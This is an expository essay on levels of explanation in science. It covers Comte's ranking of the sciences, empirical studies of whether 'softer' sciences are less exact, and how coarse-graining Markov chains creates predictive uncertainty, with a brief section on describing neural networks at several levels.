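# Levels of explanation in science, why higher levels are less exact, and whether AI systems follow the pattern

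## Comte's ranking of the sciences, and what "level" and "exact" mean

A level of explanation is a way of describing a system with its own variables. A physicist might describe a glass of water by the position and speed of every molecule in it, while a cook needs only its temperature and volume. People usually call levels lower the closer they are to physics and higher the closer they are to minds and societies. Higher levels use fewer or broader variables. Explanations at different levels need not compete. *Levels of Explanation* (Robertson and Wilson, 2024) gives the example of a bushfire. Lightning may explain the fire at the level of weather, while climate change explains it at the level of climate.

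Higher-level descriptions are often said to be less exact. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can predict a recession or a revolution that way. The French philosopher Auguste Comte (1798–1857) built this contrast into a ranking of all the sciences. Whether he was right, and why exactness should fall at higher levels, have recently become practical questions for artificial neural networks, because engineers can read every number inside a network but often describe its behaviour in psychological terms.

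### Comte's order

Comte studied at the École Polytechnique, the elite engineering school in Paris, and published his *Cours de philosophie positive* between 1830 and 1842. He came to the subject through politics. As *The Significance of Auguste Comte* (Schmaus, Pickering and Bourdeau, 2018) explains, he hoped that a new science of society would give France a basis for order after the Revolution and the Napoleonic Wars. He called this science social physics or sociology, and he needed to place it among the others.

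In *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte*, Harriet Martineau's English version of the *Cours*, Comte held that only one of the 720 possible orders of the six sciences is right. He looked for that order by asking which kinds of phenomena depend on which. He assumed that whatever occurs in the most cases must depend least on the particulars of any one case, so the most general phenomena are also the simplest. He thought a student should begin with those and work towards the more particular and complex.

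Comte then derives the order from a series of divisions. He first separates inorganic matter from living bodies, because living bodies have all the properties of inorganic matter and some of their own. Within inorganic nature, he separates the heavens from the earth, where gravitation acts on everything but so do many other influences. He therefore thought that computing everything that determines the motion of an ordinary solid body was more intricate than the hardest problem in astronomy. He divides terrestrial science into physics and chemistry, because weight, heat and electricity all affect a chemical reaction, which adds something of its own. He divides the study of living things into physiology, which concerns the individual, and social physics, which adds the influence of individuals on one another and of each generation on the next.

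Comte ranked the sciences in the order astronomy, physics, chemistry, physiology, and social physics. He added mathematics as a sixth science and placed it first, as the basis of the others. He considered its abstract part, the calculus, purely an instrument of reasoning. He counted geometry and mechanics as natural sciences, which rest on observation like the others but deal with the simplest and most general phenomena. He ranked only the sciences that look for general laws and left out subjects such as zoology and botany, which apply those laws to things that actually exist.

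Along the series, generality falls, complexity rises, and each science depends on those before it but not on those after. The claim about dependence is the least straightforward. Comte writes that chemical phenomena do not influence mechanical ones in return, but in the next sentence he says that chemical action involves something that modifies weight, heat and electricity. He also grants that social conditions modify how physiological laws operate. Presumably he meant that the laws of an earlier science hold everywhere unchanged, while their results in a given case depend on what else is present. For example, a famine stunts children's growth without altering any law of physiology. This would also explain why he refused to treat social physics as an appendix to physiology, because someone who knew only the physiological laws would not be able to predict the famine.

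### Precision and certainty

Comte intended the ranking partly as a guide to how perfect each science is, meaning how precise its knowledge is and how clearly its branches relate to each other. He argued that phenomena that depend on few others are more precise in themselves, and that the study of living things is therefore less exact than the study of inorganic matter, and the study of earthly matter less exact than astronomy. He even held that the scope for applying mathematics to a subject is exactly proportional to its rank. He argued for this from the ranking itself, not from measurements, and statistical tests came much later.

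He then warned readers against confusing precision with certainty. Precision is how specific a statement is, and certainty is how sure anyone can be that it is true. The claim that the angles of a triangle add up to three right angles is perfectly precise but absurd, because they add up to two. It is certain that every man will die, though this doesn't specify when or how. Comte concluded that if sociology is less precise than astronomy, this is because people have not fully mastered its phenomena, not because the science is less certain.

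That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what he had just written. Comte asserted both that complex phenomena are less precise in themselves and that the shortfall lies in people's mastery. More research might close the gap with astronomy if only the second claim is true, but not if the first is.

Precision and certainty are distinct but related. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that increasing one always reduces the other. Rescher's *Epistemetrics* expresses this idea as the inequality *s* × *d* ≤ constant, where *s* is the security of a claim and *d* is its detail. In Rescher's example, someone guessing a tree's height may be quite sure that it is 25 feet, give or take 5, virtually certain that it is 25 feet, give or take 10, and completely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards.

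Such a constant could come from the spread of errors in guesses of this kind. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 feet. Let *s* be the probability that the true height falls in the stated range, and *d* be one divided by the width of that range. A range of 25 ± 1 feet has a probability of 20 per cent, ± 5 has 79 per cent, and ± 10 has 99 per cent. The product *s* × *d* is then 0.099, 0.079 and 0.049, and it cannot exceed 0.10, the height of the curve at its peak. Someone using an instrument with errors a quarter as large has a limit of 0.40 and can give the height to within a foot with 68 per cent confidence. The trade-off between confidence and precision therefore holds for a fixed body of evidence, and better evidence can improve both.

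The trade-off between precision and security fits Comte's ranking fairly well. Sociologists, whose subject allows little exactness, have to choose between vague statements that are safe and specific ones that often fail. The trade-off fits less well with his confidence that every science is certain. Duhem thought that the detail of physics made its laws less secure than everyday knowledge. Rescher's example is the claim that pure lead melts at 327.7 degrees Celsius, which applies to every piece of lead. Careful measurement could overturn that claim, but not the claim that dogs can bark.

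### Spencer's objection

In *The Classification of the Sciences* (1864), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that no single series of sciences can represent either their logical dependence or their history. He sorted them into three groups. Logic and mathematics treat relations apart from things. Mechanics, physics and chemistry isolate one kind of force at a time. Astronomy, geology, biology, psychology and sociology treat things whole, with every force acting at once. Astronomy and sociology, the first and last of Comte's five natural sciences, therefore belong to the same group. In Spencer's account, the groups had also grown up together, with workers in one solving problems that came from another. Comte had conceded a little of this himself. He admitted that nobody can set out astronomy completely without optics, a branch of physics, but he considered this a minor defect.

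Spencer also pointed out that Comte used "abstract" and "general" as though they meant the same thing. A general truth holds in many actual cases. For example, all birds are warm-blooded, and each living bird shows this completely. An abstract truth describes what would happen without any interference. For example, a moving body left to itself continues in a straight line at constant speed, but no actual body does this because something always acts on it.

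If Spencer's grouping is right, the abstractness of astronomy cannot explain its precision. That precision more likely comes from the layout of the solar system, where a few heavy bodies move far apart through nearly empty space and one force outweighs the rest. Precision would then depend on how many causes matter in a given system, and a ranking of whole sciences would be only a rough guide to it.

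### Three orderings behind the word "level"

Modern philosophers more often speak of levels than of a series of sciences, and they use the word for at least three different orderings.

One ordering of levels runs from parts to wholes. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam set out the classic version in 1958, with elementary particles at the bottom, then atoms, molecules, cells, many-celled organisms and social groups. Everything on one level consists of things from the level below. Christian List reviews the difficulties with this ordering in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection. In an example he takes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, a slab of marble consists of smaller pieces of marble, but nobody would place the slab on a higher level than the pieces. A computer has both physical and computational properties, so it is unclear which level the computer belongs to.

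List also describes an ordering by detail, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. The fully detailed conditions a system could be in are its microstates. A coarser description groups many microstates into one macrostate and ignores the differences between them, which is called coarse-graining. Three tossed coins have eight microstates, but someone who records only the number of heads has four macrostates. One description is higher than another if it merges the other's groups without splitting any. In many pairs, neither description is higher. "How many heads?" and "How did the first coin land?" are both coarser than the full record, but neither answer always determines the other. List says that biology and geology, similarly, may each sit above physics without either sitting above the other. Robertson and Wilson add that coarse-graining is easy. Dropping a decimal place produces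 a new description without adding insight, so a useful level needs variables that help to explain something.

A description also has a scope, which is wide if the description applies to many cases. Comte and modern philosophers seem to disagree about how scope changes with level. Comte held that the later sciences are less general, because gravitation acts on every body while the laws of society concern only creatures that live in groups. Modern writers often praise higher-level explanations for being more general. Putnam's example, from 1975, is a square peg that will not go through a round hole. If the peg measures an inch along each side, its diagonal is about 1.4 inches, so it cannot pass through a hole one inch across, whether it is made of wood, steel or ice. An explanation from the positions of the atoms would cover only that one peg. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, which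 means that many different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level state.

Angela Potochnik, in another chapter of the same collection, notes that philosophers also praise physics for its generality when they compare it with biology or economics. Most of the conflict disappears if we distinguish a law from an explanation that uses it. The laws of atomic physics hold everywhere, and in that sense Comte was right. But an explanation of the peg that uses those laws must also include the position of every atom, so it applies only to that peg. The geometrical explanation applies to any rigid peg, though not to one made of wet clay. Potochnik's general point is that a description becomes general by leaving things out, and two descriptions that leave out different things may be general in different respects, with no way to rank them.

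The orderings conflict even in astronomy, where Comte's ranking of the natural sciences begins. An astronomer who computes an orbit treats a planet as a single body with a mass, a position and a velocity. The planet is enormous, and this description discards nearly all its detail, yet the law of gravitation has about the widest scope of any law. Astronomy is therefore high-level in both size and detail, although it is the most precise of Comte's five natural sciences. Anyone who holds that exactness falls as levels rise has to specify which ordering they mean. The ordering by detail is the most useful here because it compares two descriptions of the same system.

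### Three senses of "exact"

People call a law exact if it has no exceptions, a prediction exact if its error is small, and a statement exact if it is highly specific. Often only some of these properties are present. "Every man will die" has no exceptions but is not specific. The law of inertia has no exceptions either, but using it alone to predict where a thrown ball will land would give a large error. The melting point of lead seems exact in all three senses, but Rescher suggests that pieces of pure lead might turn out to melt over a range of temperatures centred on 327.7 degrees. The law that lead melts at exactly 327.7 degrees would then be false, though predictions from it could still be very good if the range were narrow.

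In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill, who drew on his reading of Comte's *Cours*, calls a science exact when its laws cover all the causes that influence its phenomena, minor as well as major. His example of an inexact science is the study of tides. The pull of the sun and moon accounts for most of any tide, and scientists can compute that part for any coast. The rest depends on the shape of the sea bed, the closeness of the shores and the wind, which nobody knows fully, so predictions are only roughly right. Astronomy was also inexact until astronomers traced the causes of the small disturbances in the planets' motions as well as those of their main course. On Mill's view, a science can become exact, which agrees with Comte's remark about mastery but not with his remark about phenomena in themselves.

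Mill considered human conduct a harder case. He thought no statement about how people will act can be both precise and universally true, because a person's character depends on everything that has happened to them, and no two people have the same history. Even with a perfect theory, we would lack the data. But he added that what is only probable of individuals taken at random can be certain of large masses of people. A prediction about a nation may therefore have a much smaller error than a prediction about one of its citizens, in which case the coarser description is more dependable.

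Fields that apply physics can also be inexact. *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, 1960) counts engineering and medicine as inexact, along with most of the social sciences. An engineer who relies on the laws of physics can still give only a rough date for when a particular bridge will need repair. This does not refute Comte, who was ranking the sciences that seek general laws, but it does mean that good laws at the lowest level don't guarantee small errors when people apply them.

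The practical sense of "exactness" is the most useful for comparing levels. In this sense, a description is more exact when predictions made with it have smaller errors and fewer exceptions. Precision is different, and means how specific those predictions are. A forecaster can always gain exactness by giving up precision, for example by predicting "some rain" instead of "12 millimetres of rain". A fair comparison between two levels therefore has to test both on the same question, or at least keep track of how much easier one question is.

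### Whether there is one ladder

Some philosophers doubt that the world has a single ladder of levels, or any levels at all. List keeps levels but arranges them like a branching tree, and he sees no contradiction in supposing that they go down forever without reaching a bottom. Potochnik wants philosophers to stop using levels altogether when they discuss explanation, and she bases her case on what researchers do. To explain why some people are unusually aggressive, neuroscientists look at neural pathways, molecular geneticists at genes, and sociologists at social surroundings. They are picking out different causes, some of which act on one another, rather than describing one thing in more or less detail. Genes influence how a brain develops, but a brain is not made of genes in the way that a wall is made of bricks. Potochnik is suspicious of the stock examples, such as the atoms of the peg,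 because no scientist studies them.

Her objection counts against Comte's ranking, which orders whole sciences with different subject matter. It has less force against the coarse-graining of a single system, where both descriptions concern the same thing by construction. But for most systems of interest, nobody can list the microstates. Many philosophers believe that a psychological description of a person coarse-grains some physical description of the same person, but none can check this in detail.

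### Neural networks

The microstate of an artificial neural network can be inspected. The network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them little by little to improve the outputs, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes for a particular input. A language model is a large neural network that has been trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It can be described at several levels. The lowest is the arithmetic itself, with every weight and activation, which amounts to billions of numbers. At the next level, researchers look for features, which are patterns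 of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as a place name or a line of computer code, and for circuits, which are connected groups of internal parts that do a job together. A higher level describes the algorithm the network carries out, such as the steps it uses to add two numbers, without specifying which weights are involved. At the highest level, people describe the model's goals and character in a few words, as when they call it honest or say it is trying to finish a task.

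## Whether sciences higher in the ranking are measurably less exact

Comte made no measurements, but since about 1970 sociologists, psychologists and others have looked for countable differences between the sciences. Most of them measured how far the researchers in a field agree with one another, rather than exactness itself, on the assumption that exact results leave less to argue about. They usually call physics "hard" and sociology "soft", and many of them put physics at the top of the hierarchy rather than the bottom.

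### Agreement in textbooks and at the research front

The sociologist Stephen Cole compared the natural and social sciences in *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983). He separated the core of a science, the theories and facts that textbooks teach as settled, from its research front, the new work that others will mostly contradict or forget. Physics has a larger and firmer core, and its university textbooks are more consistent with each other. Cole found little difference at the research front. For example, reviewers of grant applications to the US National Science Foundation disagreed about as much in physics as in the social sciences. He concluded that the hierarchy is at least partly a myth.

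That conclusion seems too strong. The research front of any science consists of unsettled questions, so we should expect disagreement there even in an exact science. The number of disputes that eventually end matters more, and the firmer core in physics suggests that more of them end in that field.

A few years later, in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, the statistician Larry Hedges compared results instead of opinions. Physicists and psychologists both pool repeated measurements of the same thing and check whether they differ by more than their stated errors allow. Hedges pointed out that both groups use essentially the same method for this, and he found a similar level of consistency in both fields. But this is consistency relative to the stated error. Two measurements of a particle's mass might disagree by three times their stated error, and so might two estimates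 of a teaching method's benefit, even if the error is one part in a million for the mass and half the size of the benefit for the teaching method. The two pairs would be equally inconsistent, but the physicists would know their quantity far more exactly.

Simonton (2004), in *Psychology's status as a scientific discipline*, combined seven indicators into one score. They included the ratio of theories to laws in introductory textbooks, the space that journals give to graphs, the speed at which papers go out of date, and agreement among reviewers. He checked the score against five other indicators, such as how often lecturers pause when they teach undergraduates and how old scientists are when they receive a Nobel Prize. The sciences ranked in the order physics, chemistry, biology, psychology, sociology, which is Comte's order with psychology added. The gaps between them were uneven, however,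 and psychology scored much closer to biology than to sociology. Some of the indicators are also only remotely related to exactness, and it is unclear, for example, how pauses in a lecture relate to the error in a prediction.

### How often researchers confirm their hypotheses

Daniele Fanelli, who studies how science works, tried a measure closer to the research itself. Where theories and methods are loose, researchers have more freedom in choosing what to test and how to analyse it, so they should find what they expected more often. Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, sampled 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis and recorded whether the authors reported at least partial support for it.

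In space science, 70.2 per cent of the papers reported support for a hypothesis they tested, or about 2.4 positive papers for every negative one. In psychology and psychiatry, 91.5 per cent did, or about 10.8 for every negative one. After adjusting for papers that tested several hypotheses, Fanelli estimated that the odds of a positive result were about five times higher in psychology and psychiatry, and in economics and business, than in space science. After a further adjustment for applied research, the odds in the social sciences as a whole were 2.3 times those in the physical sciences, with the biological sciences in between.

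Results overlapped a lot between disciplines. Papers in general social science journals had only slightly higher odds of a positive result than papers in chemistry, and lower odds than papers in molecular biology. Applied fields showed no trend, because positive results were common in all of them. A paper's discipline and whether it tested several hypotheses together accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, by the usual approximate measure.

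A positive result may also mean different things in different fields, as the psychologist Paul Meehl (1990) argued. He distinguished strong theories, which predict a number, from weak theories, which predict only that one group will score higher than another or that two things will go together. If a physicist's theory predicts that a quantity is 4.20, better instruments and more data make the test harder to pass, because they can reveal that the quantity is really 4.23. But if a psychologist's theory predicts only that anxious people sleep less, more data makes the test easier to pass, because two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average. With enough data, the psychologist will nearly always find some difference, and it will be in the predicted direction about half the time even if the theory is worthless.

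Differences in what the hypotheses claim may explain Fanelli's figures better than bias does, and he acknowledged that the kind of hypothesis varies between fields. This would still support part of Comte's view, because a theory that predicts only a direction is less precise than one that predicts a number, whether or not anyone has distorted the data to fit it.

### Habits of writing and citing

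Fanelli and Glänzel (2013) ran a much larger test in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*. They took 28,893 papers from journals in 12 disciplines, all published at the start of 2012, and measured features that should vary with how much researchers agree.

| Feature | Expected where researchers agree more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | More per paper | Shared aims and methods make teamwork easier |
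| Length | Fewer pages | Authors have less background to defend |
| References | Fewer, more recent, and fewer of them to books | Disputes end sooner and questions are narrower |
| Sources cited | Less varied | Work concentrates on a few agreed topics |
| Title | More words for each page of text | The question is well defined |
| "I" and "we" in the abstract | Less frequent | Claims lean less on the author's own judgement |
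| References shared with other papers | Many in common with a few papers | Studies cluster around definite problems |

Fanelli and Glänzel compared three predictions. If the sciences form a hierarchy, these features should change gradually from the physical to the biological to the social sciences. If there are "two cultures", the natural sciences should resemble each other and differ from the social sciences. If the sciences have no order, the features should be scattered. Biology is therefore the test case, because it should fall in the middle only if there is a hierarchy. They also split biology in two, expecting molecular biology and biochemistry to be closer to physics, and the study of whole plants, animals and ecosystems to be closer to social science.

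With three minor exceptions, every feature put the biological sciences in the middle, with the molecular fields closer to physics. The average number of authors was highest in molecular biology and biochemistry, not physics. The use of "I" and "we", probably the feature most shaped by convention, fitted the hierarchy less well. The age of references, which many earlier researchers had treated as the best sign of a hard science, was among the weakest predictors. The finer ranking of disciplines was also less tidy than the broad one. Papers in psychology and psychiatry shared references less coherently than papers in economics, although economists study larger systems.

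Sociologists may write long papers and cite books simply because they learn to. Fanelli and Glänzel answer that no single author controls the pattern of shared references across a field. They also argue that many social scientists would like their work to have the standing of physics, so if habits were a free choice, most disciplines would look like astrophysics. This is a fair argument that something constrains the habits, but the constraint does not have to be the complexity of the subject. Physicists, for example, may work in large teams because their instruments are expensive. Fanelli and Glänzel say that the causes are far from understood and that complexity is the best explanation available.

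Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, looked at the words instead. They sampled titles and abstracts from eight disciplines between 1991 and 2011, and assumed that researchers who agree on their questions and methods will keep using the same terms. Their score for consensus is

consensus = 1 − *H* / log *V*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

Here *p* is the share of the text that a given word takes up, the sum runs over all the different words, and *V* is the number of different words. *H* is the entropy, which reaches its maximum of log *V* when every word is equally common. If a discipline used only four words and each made up a quarter of the text, the score would be 0. If one word made up 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the score would be 0.32.

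The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences, and economics and psychology scored higher than sociology and political science. Evans and colleagues also measured stability, how much the most used words stay the same from one three-year period to the next. Physics was the most stable and political science the least, but economics was more stable than biology. They intended a third measure, the turnover of the whole vocabulary, to capture the pace of discovery. The natural sciences again scored higher than the social sciences, but chemistry and biology ranked above physics, and sociology and political science ranked above economics and psychology.

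Differences in sample size could by themselves produce much of this order in the consensus and stability scores. For each three-year period, the physics samples contained about 450,000 to 980,000 words and the sociology samples about 18,000 to 58,000. A larger sample of ordinary prose mostly adds rare words, which raise log *V* faster than they raise *H*, so its consensus score tends to be higher whatever the subject. A larger sample also gives steadier word counts, which makes successive periods look more alike. Evans and colleagues got similar results from other and broader samples, but those results rule out this explanation only if the samples were closer to each other in size.

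### What agreement leaves out

All these studies measure agreement or publishing habits, and none measures how far predictions miss. Researchers can agree on something false, or disagree for reasons that have little to do with error, so a field's level of agreement may not match the accuracy of its predictions.

The science writer Philip Ball raised a version of this second point in *Fuelling physics envy?* (2013), soon after the 2013 study appeared. He accepted that the differences between disciplines are real and worth knowing about, but objected to treating disagreement as a deficit. Many questions in politics, economics and history may have no single scientific answer, and several models that don't quite fit together may serve people better than one that everyone accepts. He also disliked the words "hard" and "soft", which suggest that physicists are cleverer or more rigorous, and the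 word "hierarchy", which suggests a ranking by status. In his view, physicists can answer most of their questions securely because those questions are the easiest to isolate in an experiment.

Ball's complaint about status does not affect the measurements, and his explanation of why physics does well is close to Comte's. His point about agreement is more damaging. If two schools of historians emphasise different causes of a war, their disagreement lowers any score for consensus, even though neither has made a prediction that failed.

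### Replication and the size of errors

Replication, in which researchers ask the same question of new data to see whether they get the same answer, is a more direct test. There is reason to expect it to succeed less often when the subject is more complex. *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* argues that causes in complex systems tend to be weaker, more numerous and more dependent on context, so a finding is less likely to hold in a new place or at a later date.

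The results so far come mostly from the upper part of Comte's ranking. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* describes a psychology project that repeated 100 studies. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repeats found one in the same direction. A similar project in experimental economics repeated 18 studies and succeeded in 61 per cent of cases. With so few studies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent.

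A larger project, SCORE, retested 274 results from papers in psychology, economics, sociology, education, business and political science. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports that roughly half of the claims held up, with similar success rates in each field. On average, the new effects were less than half as large as the original ones. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) reports that the overall success rate ranges from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent, depending on the criterion for success. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one repeat, at the usual sample sizes, often contain too little information to settle whether a result has replicated.

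Villaseñor and Nax also compared 31 replication projects and found no robust link between a project's field and its success rate. This is weak evidence against Comte, because the projects covered psychology, psychiatry, the behavioural and social sciences, and behavioural ecology, but no physics or chemistry. Comte would have put most of these fields under social physics, so his ranking does not predict a difference between, say, economics and education.

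Results in social science also depend on the investigator's choices. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the original data from 100 papers. Because the data were the same, every difference came from decisions such as how to define a variable or handle missing values. The reanalysis reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74 per cent of cases, but only 34 per cent of reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and only 57 per cent came within 0.20. So analysts agree on the direction of an effect much more often than on its size. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, drew on 86 published studies of this kind and concluded that differences in design and analysis cause at least as much variation as chance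 differences in who is sampled. Published margins of error normally cover only sampling. Including a second, independent source of error of equal size would make them about 1.4 times as wide.

For physics, the best evidence is historical. *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* (2026) describes how successive measurements of physical constants and particle properties often start too close to earlier published values, because physicists hesitate to report a large departure, and then slowly settle on one number. According to the same paper, estimates in social science rarely settle. The paper's explanation is that a physicist can take an apparatus apart, test each piece and rebuild it, while a social scientist with a given set of data usually cannot check most of the assumptions behind the analysis. Laboratory biologists can intervene in this way too, but many of their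 results have also failed to replicate, partly because their samples are small.

This contrast between settling and not settling is the closest thing here to a comparison of exactness, but it rests on selected cases, not a random sample of measurements. Working standards point in the same direction. In *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Orona Avakian quote a rule of thumb about *R*², the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for. Natural scientists typically dismiss a model with an *R*² below 0.6, while social scientists may accept 0.1. Compared with always guessing the average, a model with an *R*² of 0.6 reduces the typical size of errors by 37 per cent, and one with an *R*² of 0.1 reduces it by 5 per cent. But the *R*² thresholds are standards for publication, not measured performance, and a social scientist who reports an *R*² of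 0.1 may only want to know whether some factor matters at all.

Physics is probably much more exact than the social sciences. The evidence that exactness declines steadily through chemistry and biology is weaker, because it comes mainly from how people in those fields write and cite.

### Who chooses the question

Even a real gap in performance need not come from the complexity of the subject. Herrmann and colleagues, who are philosophers of science, suggest two other causes. They treat a discipline as a set of prediction tasks, each with its own difficulty, and assume that people judge a discipline by its most successful predictions. Physics, for example, impresses people because astronomers can predict months ahead where a comet will appear, and people don't think less of it because physicists can't predict the path of a falling leaf.

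The first proposed cause is "rigid demands", meaning that economists have less freedom than physicists to choose problems they can solve. A physicist who cannot predict the motion of single gas particles may study pressure and temperature instead, but an economist must answer a central bank's question about inflation, however hard it is.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and that two fields draw their tasks at random from that range, with every value equally likely. The chance that a single task is harder than *x* is 1 − *x*, so the chance that all *n* tasks are harder than *x* is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the average difficulty of the easiest task, 1/(*n* + 1). That is 1/11, or about 0.09, in a field with 10 tasks, and 1/101, or about 0.01, in a field with 100. The second field's best result looks about nine times as good, although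 a typical task has a difficulty of 0.5 in both fields.

The second cause, "fruit in the hand", is that evolution and upbringing have already taught people to solve the easy problems about human behaviour. If someone in a quiet room suddenly screams and smashes a glass, everyone else will look up in alarm. This prediction is extremely reliable, but no psychologist would get credit for it. In the field with 10 tasks, removing the easiest one raises the average difficulty of the easiest remaining task from 1/11 to 2/11, while removing one at random raises it only to 1/10. People have no such head start with chemical reactions, so chemists could claim their easy successes as discoveries.

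Both mechanisms concern the best results in a field. They may explain the reputation of physics, but they don't directly apply to a random sample of papers, such as Fanelli's. Rigid demands would affect the average paper only if physicists abandoned their hard questions and published mostly on the ones that turned out to be manageable. This is plausible, but it is not part of the model.

Herrmann and colleagues expect their two hypotheses to explain very little of the gap. They give a probability of about 50 per cent that the hypotheses together account for more than 1 per cent of the variation between disciplines, and at most 1 per cent that they account for more than half of it. They think task difficulty really does differ between fields, a difference the simple case leaves out by drawing both sets from the same range. The freedom to change the question also helps only if an easier question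 exists. An economist free to study anything might still find nothing in an economy that behaves as regularly as the pressure of a gas.

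## How leaving out detail makes a prediction uncertain

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where any molecule is, because the details that pressure leaves out barely affect future pressure. Other summaries leave out details that do affect what is being predicted, so predictions from them are uncertain even if the underlying system follows strict rules. A precise condition separates the two cases, and it does not depend on how much detail a summary leaves out.

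### When groups of states have a law of their own

Coarse-graining assigns each microstate to exactly one macrostate, so the macrostate cannot change unless the microstate does. But the microstate can change while the macrostate stays the same.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) gives a test for whether macrostates, which are groups of microstates, have a law of their own. The test compares two ways to predict the next group. The first lets the microstate develop for one step and then looks up its group. The second looks up the group first and then applies a rule that mentions only groups. If some rule of this kind makes the two predictions agree from every starting microstate, the groups have an exact law. The paper reserves the word "level" for descriptions that pass this test at least approximately. Researchers use a similar comparison to check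 whether a neural network follows a proposed algorithm.

The rule for microstates may involve chance. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell showed that the groups also form a Markov chain, whatever the starting probabilities of the states, if and only if all the states within each group have the same total probability of moving to any given group. A chain with this property is called lumpable for that grouping.

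Kemeny and Snell's example, which Atay and colleagues repeat, is the weather in the Land of Oz. After sun, the chances are 1/2 for rain and 1/2 for snow. After rain, they are 1/4 for sun, 1/2 for rain and 1/4 for snow. After snow, they are 1/4 for sun, 1/4 for rain and 1/2 for snow. Merging rain and snow into "bad weather" gives an exact law, because sun has a probability of 1/4 after either. Merging sun and rain into "no snow" does not, because snow has a probability of 1/2 after sun but only 1/4 after rain. Someone who knows only that it isn't snowing today therefore cannot give one correct probability for snow tomorrow.

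### A cycle of four states

Leaving out detail can create uncertainty even when nothing in a system is random. Suppose a system steps through four states in the fixed order 1→2→3→4→1. Anyone who knows the present state can predict every later one. Now suppose that all four states are equally likely and an observer can see only whether the present state is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). A low reading is equally likely to mean state 1, which is followed by another low reading, or state 2, which is followed by a high one. High readings are just as ambiguous. The next reading is therefore as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin, an amount of uncertainty known as one bit.

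Now suppose the observer sees only whether the state is odd or even. Both odd states lead to even ones and both even states lead to odd ones, so the readings alternate forever and the observer can predict them perfectly.

The low/high and odd/even groupings discard the same amount of detail. Specifying one of four equally likely states takes two bits, and specifying one of two equally likely groups takes one, so each grouping loses one bit. The next reading depends on the lost bit only with the low/high grouping, so how much certainty the observer loses depends on the choice of variables.

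The odd/even law also holds no matter how likely each state is, but the 50/50 prediction depends on all four being equally likely. If nine out of ten low readings came from state 1, the observer should give another low reading a probability of 0.9.

Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and only three of them give this cycle an exact law. One separates odd states from even ones, another keeps all four states apart, and the third puts them all in one group, where the law is exact only because the system never leaves the group. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that putting every state in one group always passes tests of consistency, so a useful higher-level description must also offer some improvement. Good groupings soon become hard to find as the number of states grows, because even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. *Strong aggregation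 of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) describes finding the right grouping, and checking that it meets the condition, as the main challenge.

### What memory can recover

The observer who sees only low and high can predict better by keeping a record. The readings run low, low, high, high, and then repeat. A low reading after a high one must come from state 1, and a low reading after a low one must come from state 2. Any two successive readings identify the state, so the observer can predict every later reading. Under the resulting law, each reading is the opposite of the one two steps earlier.

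*Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) gives a general definition, under which a chain is *k*-lumpable if the last *k* groups predict the next group as well as the full history of groups does. The four-state cycle is therefore 2-lumpable under the low/high grouping. Knowing a Markov chain's past never improves predictions for someone who knows its present microstate, but, as *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) notes, it can help someone who knows only the present group.

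However, adding memory to the low/high description makes it as detailed as the original, because two successive readings have four possible combinations, one for each microstate. The odd/even description needs only two states.

In Oz, remembering earlier days recovers very little of the missing detail. A forecaster who records only snow and no snow should give tomorrow's snow a probability of 37.5 per cent on the first snowless day after snow, 30 per cent on the second and about 32 per cent on the third. As the snowless spell continues, the probability settles near 31.7 per cent. It never reaches the values a forecaster who recorded sun and rain separately would give, which are 50 per cent after sun and 25 per cent after rain.

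Atay and colleagues derive an equation that divides the loss into two parts. For a forecaster who knows only the present group, the information that the microstate would add equals the information that past groups add plus the information that only the microstate can supply. In the four-state cycle, past groups supply the whole missing bit. In Oz, they supply about 7 per cent of what knowing today's actual weather would add.

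### Why some groupings work

Exact laws for groups of states are unusual. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging the states of a Markov chain typically destroys the Markov property. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe lumpability, in which the property survives merging, as the exception.

Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, attributes many of the exceptions to symmetry. In the four-state cycle, the rule stays the same if we swap label 1 with 3 and, at the same time, 2 with 4. The odd/even grouping merges exactly the states whose labels we swapped. If we instead swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the step 1→2 becomes 2→1, which breaks the rule. Symmetry guarantees an exact law, but some groupings without symmetry also have one.

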